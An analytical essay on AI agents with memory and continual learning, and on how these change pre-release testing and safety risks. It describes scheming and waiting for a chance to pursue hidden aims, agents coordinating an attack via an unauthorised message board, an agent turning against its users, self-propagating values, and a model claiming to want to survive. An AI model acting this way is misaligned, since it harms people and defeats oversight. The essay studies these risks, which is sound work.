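Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that AI should remain a tool, like Google Maps. A tool works out the best action and displays it, while an agent takes that action itself. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that agents would be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

The cost argument is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. In the GDPval figures, an expert still has to spend time reviewing even a perfect model's work, so skipping the review offers the largest remaining saving. Checking also becomes less useful as the AI improves. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern,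 from around 2007 players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

Gwern's argument fits credit decisions less well, because the owner may know things about a customer that the AI doesn't, and it takes months to find out who was right. He grants that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

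Gwern argues that being able to choose what to look at gives agents an advantage in intelligence. Researchers who can stop a medical trial as soon as the result is clear often need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. An agent can similarly choose which documents to read, how long to think and when to consult a long-term memory. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting helps, and a long enough horizon for its exploration to pay off.

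An agent can meet the second condition without long-term goals, because it only has to care about outcomes up to the point where the benefits of exploring outweigh the effort. An agent that spends five minutes reading old emails to save an hour's work needs to care only about the next hour. Gwern therefore gives good reasons to expect AIs that act, choose and use memory, but little reason to expect AIs that care what happens after their task ends.

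### Why customers pay for memory

Seth Herd, who spent more than twenty years studying how the brain handles complex thought, predicted in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that companies would add memory because it is profitable. He pointed out that people with severe amnesia like Molaison's are not very employable for office work. Even in data entry, a worker who remembers learns the common errors, and a single warning, for example that two fields are often reversed, can prevent many of them.

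Herd also argues that memory reduces the cost of computing. A reasoning model may need a long time to work something out, and a customer doesn't want to pay for that every time or risk the model failing next time. Suppose it costs £5 to work out how an old accounting program exports its data and 5p to look up the answer. Exporting the data 100 times then costs £500 without memory and just under £10 with it.

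In an earlier essay, *Real AGI* (2024), Herd expected developers to find autonomy, reflection and continuous learning relatively easy to add to LLMs. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that people are bad at designing the connections between the parts of a mind, so a system would have to learn them. Herd replied that he had worked on two projects to connect such parts and both had been a nightmare. He still expected LLMs to make the job easier, because they are flexible enough to control the other parts.

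### What companies have sold so far

When Herd wrote about memory in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. For a year, ChatGPT had been able to save facts, but it mostly did so when the user asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added that month, that goes through past conversations and selects what to keep. In June 2026, OpenAI began to release a version that also updates memories, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. OpenAI says it built this for hundreds of millions of users and "multi-year time horizons".

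Always-on agents followed within months. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent sets itself follow-up tasks across sessions until the user puts it "to sleep". In September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that each have their own cloud computer. According to The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, Anthropic and Perplexity have since released rivals, and Perplexity's chief executive expects organisations to eventually have hundreds of such agents per person. The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI later opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, including in Europe. OpenAI plans to give the agents their own email addresses and let them take part in meetings.

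Anthropic's Claude Duet is close to the agent the wholesaler might want. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* lists finding unpaid invoices and preparing payroll among Duet's uses, and says it brings over memories and skills from the user's existing account. But Duet checks the user's email and other accounts only every few hours. An agent may therefore seem "always-on" to the customer even if it is a series of short sessions with good notes.

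These agents get most of their goals from their users. A Perplexity agent gets a role and an ongoing task, such as running advertising campaigns. The task has no end date, but it doesn't require a long-term goal, just as the clerk's year of copying didn't. OpenAI's persistent mode comes closer to requiring one, because an agent that chooses its own next task has to judge which tasks will prove worth doing.

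Products that change a model's weights during use are rarer, though they have attracted some investment. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, raised $45 million to retrain customers' models on feedback from their work. Its customers include Nvidia, which is also an investor, and the legal AI company Harvey.

So Gwern and Herd were right about the direction, at least for agents and written memory. But companies' announcements are poor evidence of how much memory helps. A commenter on Herd's essay followed users' tests of ChatGPT's 2025 memory feature and saw no clear, large benefit. The commenter thought the feature only retrieved parts of a few earlier sessions and added a summary of the user.

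### What holds companies back

The memory that makes an assistant useful also stores personal information about its user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a page where users can read and correct what ChatGPT has recorded about their work, hobbies and travel, as well as settings that turn the memory off. Other businesses have also objected to AI agents. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that a large online retailer blocked Meta's agent from its shopping site, citing privacy and security.

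Companies have also limited what their agents may do. Duet asks the user before sending a message or making a payment, and it may not trade shares or move money between accounts even if the user approves. These rules preserve the human check that Gwern expected competition to remove, at least for the most serious mistakes, but they do little to restrict what the agent remembers.

Cost is mainly an obstacle to keeping separate weights for each customer. Patel calculated the loss of efficiency, and another commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that a provider can send an ordinary request to any idle machine, while a model tuned for one user has to run where its weights are stored.

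A fixed model is also easier to vouch for. Before a major release, developers usually publish a "model card" with the results of extensive tests, and the EU's AI Act and an American government framework require or recommend such reports. The results describe the model as it was on release, so they may not hold for one that keeps changing. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan discusses this problem in a talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026), and thinks it could delay the deployment of continually changing models.

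*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and Arike's 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, distinguishes two kinds of learning. The first is limited and readable, such as a file of notes. The second can take a model arbitrarily far from the tested version in ways nobody can read. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell models that learn in the second way to the public, especially if notes are enough to automate most office jobs. But somebody might release an open model of that kind, and if it were much more capable, companies would be tempted to follow. Companies might also keep such models for their own research and sell tested snapshots of them, in which case outsiders would see little of the models that had changed most.

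### Which dangers need which capacities

The dangers of AI can come from different kinds of systems, though people often discuss them as if they all came from one. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay that endorses Gwern's argument, distinguishes an AI that decides to kill someone and plans how to do it from one that kills by accident or through misuse. The table extends this distinction to the disputed capacities.

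| Danger | What it requires of the AI | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to carry out an attack | Enough skill to help within one session | The attacker has the long-term goal and remembers the earlier steps |
| An agent does great damage during a task | Access to something important | Its instructions or a fault in its training |
| People stop checking AI decisions and lose control of an institution | Decisions that usually look good | Competition between firms or armies |
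| An AI's values change after release | Memory, or weights that change during use | Its work and the people it deals with |
| A bad habit spreads from one copy to others | Records or weight changes that copies share | The first copy's experience |
| An AI behaves well until it can safely pursue an aim of its own | An aim that outlasts the session, and some way to carry it | Training, or what it has learned since |

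None of these dangers requires a lifelong inner monologue, though difficult plans probably do require many steps of reasoning in order.

Misuse and accidents don't require memory across sessions, continuity, online learning or long-term goals either. A model that forgets everything at the end of each session can still give a dangerous answer or destroy a database during one. Removing its memory would not be enough to prevent such harm, so safety measures have to limit what the AI can do and who can use it.

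The third danger is that people hand over decisions to AI themselves, which requires the AI to have good judgement but not to want power. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones, with signs that heavy workloads were leading overseers to approve actions with little scrutiny. A mild version of this occurred at a software company studied by He and colleagues, where human review became less common as AI wrote more of the code.

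An AI that waits for its chance needs an aim beyond the current episode, in Carlsmith's sense. It doesn't necessarily need a memory feature, because its weights can store the aim. If training has given a model such an aim, the model starts every session with it and could decide independently each time to wait. With notes, it would also know what it did in earlier sessions and whether anyone noticed. Deleting an agent's notes therefore makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over many sessions, but doesn't remove the aim.

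Agents can also share information by leaving it where other agents can read it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR). Short sessions limit what agents can carry forward only if their developer also controls what each agent can write and which other agents can read it.

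### What a test before release can show

Suppose a developer tries a model on 3,000 tasks typical of its future work, and none goes badly wrong. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But this reasoning holds only while both the model and its work remain like those in the test. Oxford Martin AIGI's cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and releasing a model is meant to ensure the first of these.

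If a model's weights keep changing, testing may never catch up with the latest version. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so about 67 could appear during two weeks of testing. Chan imagines each of the 500 largest American companies having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Google's sleep method, which moves what a model has learned during use into its weights, is still research. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* suggests that if Google adopted the method, the model's knowledge would change on a schedule that outsiders couldn't see.

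A model with frozen weights can also change its behaviour if it has memory. Herd imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on something else, it concludes that AI agents are a kind of person and saves that conclusion. Its values are formally the same, but it now applies them to other AIs, and in later sessions it might protect them from its users. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian on learning where meat comes from. Blocking such beliefs without also blocking useful ones would be difficult, because both change how an agent sees its task.

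An AI that learns during use can pick up bad habits from its work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this learning to an extra stage of training whose objective is success at the job. The developer chooses the examples in earlier stages with safety in mind, but nobody does that for this stage. An agent that gets credit for every late payment it collects might learn to frighten customers, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours.

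Shared memory adds a kind of selection among values. The same post cites an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that a value is more likely to spread between copies if it gives its holder a reason to influence later ones. For example, an agent that wants its values to survive has more reason to pass them on than one that merely likes tidy spreadsheets. Values that favor their own spread could therefore become common even if they start out rare, and Mallen thinks most of them are dangerous.

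Testers could give a model an artificial memory before release, but a realistic one would be hard to make. After six months at the wholesale firm, an agent's notes would reflect a chain of events in which it wrote to a customer because of one note, recorded his reply in another and changed its approach as a result. Some developers also leave dangerous information out of the training data as a safeguard, but a model that learns well enough during use could pick it up later.

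### Replies to these worries

A developer's test results still apply much more fully when an agent learns through written notes than when its weights change. An agent with frozen weights and a file of notes is still the model that the developer tested, and the notes are just another document for it to read. The owner can also read the notes, and delete them if something looks wrong. The safety post expresses cautious optimism that tests like today's will be good enough for systems whose learning is limited and stored as text. It also says that notes show what an agent has concluded over months, which gives people something to monitor besides its current reasoning. This helps only if the notes faithfully record what affects the agent's behaviour. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose learning was all in files could start a new agent with the same files, without access to the weights.

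Learning after release could also make an AI safer. When an agent makes a harmful mistake, its developer could correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next version. Developers could also give a model a little more training in good character every day. Nobody yet knows whether methods that teach skills on the job would teach values as well.

Chan suggests checks that don't rely on a fixed model. Developers could use a monitor that takes little compute to read a model's internal activity as it works. They could also test for things that should stay the same when other things change. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The bookkeeping agent should treat two customers with the same payment record alike, whatever else it has learned. Chan says researchers have not yet applied these methods to models that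 keep learning, and she doubts they will be enough. If developers repeat a test too often, a learning model may also adapt to the test without behaving better elsewhere.

There is stronger evidence of risk from changing a model's weights than from giving it memory. Chan quotes a finding that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Herd mentions reports that ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly because of its memory feature, but says he hasn't examined them closely. He proposes giving agents memory in a simulated environment and watching how their beliefs change. This seems well worth doing now that companies sell agents with memory.

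### Whether a missing method makes the danger distant

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, May 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method, but disputes that it must therefore be a long way off. People who think that LLMs can't learn as humans do often draw both conclusions.

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer appeared and sixteen since modern deep learning began. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here, the thing that lasts is the wait for the next breakthrough of the same size. The rule treats the present as a random moment in that wait. There is then a 25% chance that at least three-quarters of it is already over. If nine years are three-quarters of the wait, the whole wait is twelve years and three remain. In general, the chance of a breakthrough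 within *r* years, when the last one was *a* years ago, is

*r* / (*a* + *r*)

This rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within a little over five. Many people who expect LLMs alone to lead to AGI give similar dates for AGI. The table applies the same rule to two other events on Alexander's list of milestones.

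| Last breakthrough | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

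The estimate depends almost entirely on which row one chooses, and the rule doesn't show how large a breakthrough AGI needs. It also uses no information about the research. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given the same 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years, but the next milestone on Alexander's list was 34 years away. One case doesn't refute the rule, which would have given about a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. The next breakthrough might also have nothing to do with learning on the job.

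Alexander calls the rule "a useful upper bound", because the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any other scientific field and AI will increasingly help them. But the rule gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next transformer. Later discoveries may also be harder to make, though he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this. He also expects companies to adopt a new method quickly, since they already have the computing power. But five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and a similar delay would turn his three to five years into eight to ten.

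He also argues, without relying on the rule, that AI companies have little reason to gamble on new methods while larger LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he says, they would try the many proposals already available, and progress would resume from where LLMs had stopped. That seems plausible for learning on the job, since researchers already have several ways to update a model's weights. But none of these methods yet lets a model learn as a person does, and lack of effort may not be the reason.

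So the 25% figure deserves little weight, but Alexander's criticism of the "therefore" doesn't depend on it. Patel thinks AI needs better learning but still expects human-level learning within 5 to 10 years, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028. Even if both forecasts are far too early, the delay would postpone only the dangers that depend on the missing method. For example, someone planning an attack with AI can already supply the goal and remember the earlier steps themselves.
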